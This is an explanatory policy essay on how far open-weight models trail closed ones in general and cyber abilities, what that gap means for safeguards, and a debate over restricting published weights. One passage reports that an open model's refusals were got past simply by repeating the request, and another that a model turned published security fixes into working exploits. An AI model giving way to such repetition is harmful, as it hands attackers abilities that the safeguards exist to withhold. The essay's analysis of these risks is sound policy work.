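Safeguards on a closed model can keep help from someone only until that person can run an open-weight model that gives the same help. How long they work therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. The difference in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

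For misuse, the gap between open-weight and frontier models in dangerous abilities matters more than their average gap. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, the leading open model in the test, GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

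| Measured by | Period | Abilities | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Models released January to September 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

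*Estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models.*

The estimates don't show whether the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the general gap as widening slightly, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed. AISI and Epoch AI also use different tests, so the small difference between their latest cyber figures may mean nothing.

The true gap could be larger. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make four months closer to eight. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard comparisons run models in a simple setup, without the coding tools that developers train them to use. AISI, however, thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance from them. It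 also cautions that its results don't cover other subjects, such as biology, or show whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

If the gap is about six months, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model in January will be available in an open one by July. After that, safeguards on the closed model can do little more to keep that ability from attackers, but closed models will probably have new abilities that need safeguards. Good safeguards on closed models therefore keep roughly the last four to seven months of progress in hacking ability from attackers, for as long as the gap lasts.

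The gap also limits how much a delay can deter a patient attacker. Someone who would need eight months to get past a provider's safeguards could instead wait six months for an open model. The open model may also be cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model and $46 with GLM-5.2. The open models' safeguards barely affected AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request worked.

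AISI calls the gap preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally capable open ones. This works only if the fixes reach users quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. A software company can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and updating users. Six months of preparation is much less useful against a biological weapon, because vaccines and stockpiles usually take longer to prepare.

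### Does restricting weights miss the target?

Gomes thinks that stopping developers from publishing the most capable open-weight models would not solve the problem these models may pose for safeguards. He argues that fine-tuning can break closed models too, and he expects restrictions to move activity out of sight, to informal channels and to providers in countries with less oversight.

His main evidence comes from controls on things other than model weights. US authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. These are good evidence that people evade restrictions, but they don't establish that restricting weights would increase misuse, since an employee using a banned chatbot is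 very different from someone planning an attack.

Gomes is more convincing about the drawbacks of restricting open weights. He cites research that found cloud data centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. Elsewhere, a hospital or ministry may have to choose between running a small open model on its own computers and sending its data abroad. A ban on publishing weights would affect these users directly. But the smaller models they can run are usually not the most dangerous ones, so a restriction limited to the most capable models would affect them less.

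Özcan and colleagues stress that published models have "no undo button", whereas a provider can still patch or withdraw a model it serves. They would therefore require developers to demonstrate that they can manage the risks before publishing more capable models. They don't accept the lack of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, because models are still becoming more capable.

Closed models can be jailbroken, and being able to patch them doesn't make them secure. But each patch forces attackers to redo some of their work, while someone who removes the safeguards from an open model never has to do it again.

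Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if a particular developer withheld its weights. Withholding them protects very little if an equally capable open model already exists. But if the model would be the most capable open one in a dangerous subject, publishing it ends the time defenders have to prepare for the abilities it adds. The decision therefore matters most for the few developers with the most capable open-weight models, and they need worst-case tests to know which abilities they would be releasing.

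Gomes would rather control the chips that run the models. He proposes hardware that can verify what it is running, and an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. This could in principle cover open and stolen models as well as those offered as a service. But he acknowledges that older chips without these controls would remain in use, and that verification on this scale raises problems for civil liberties.
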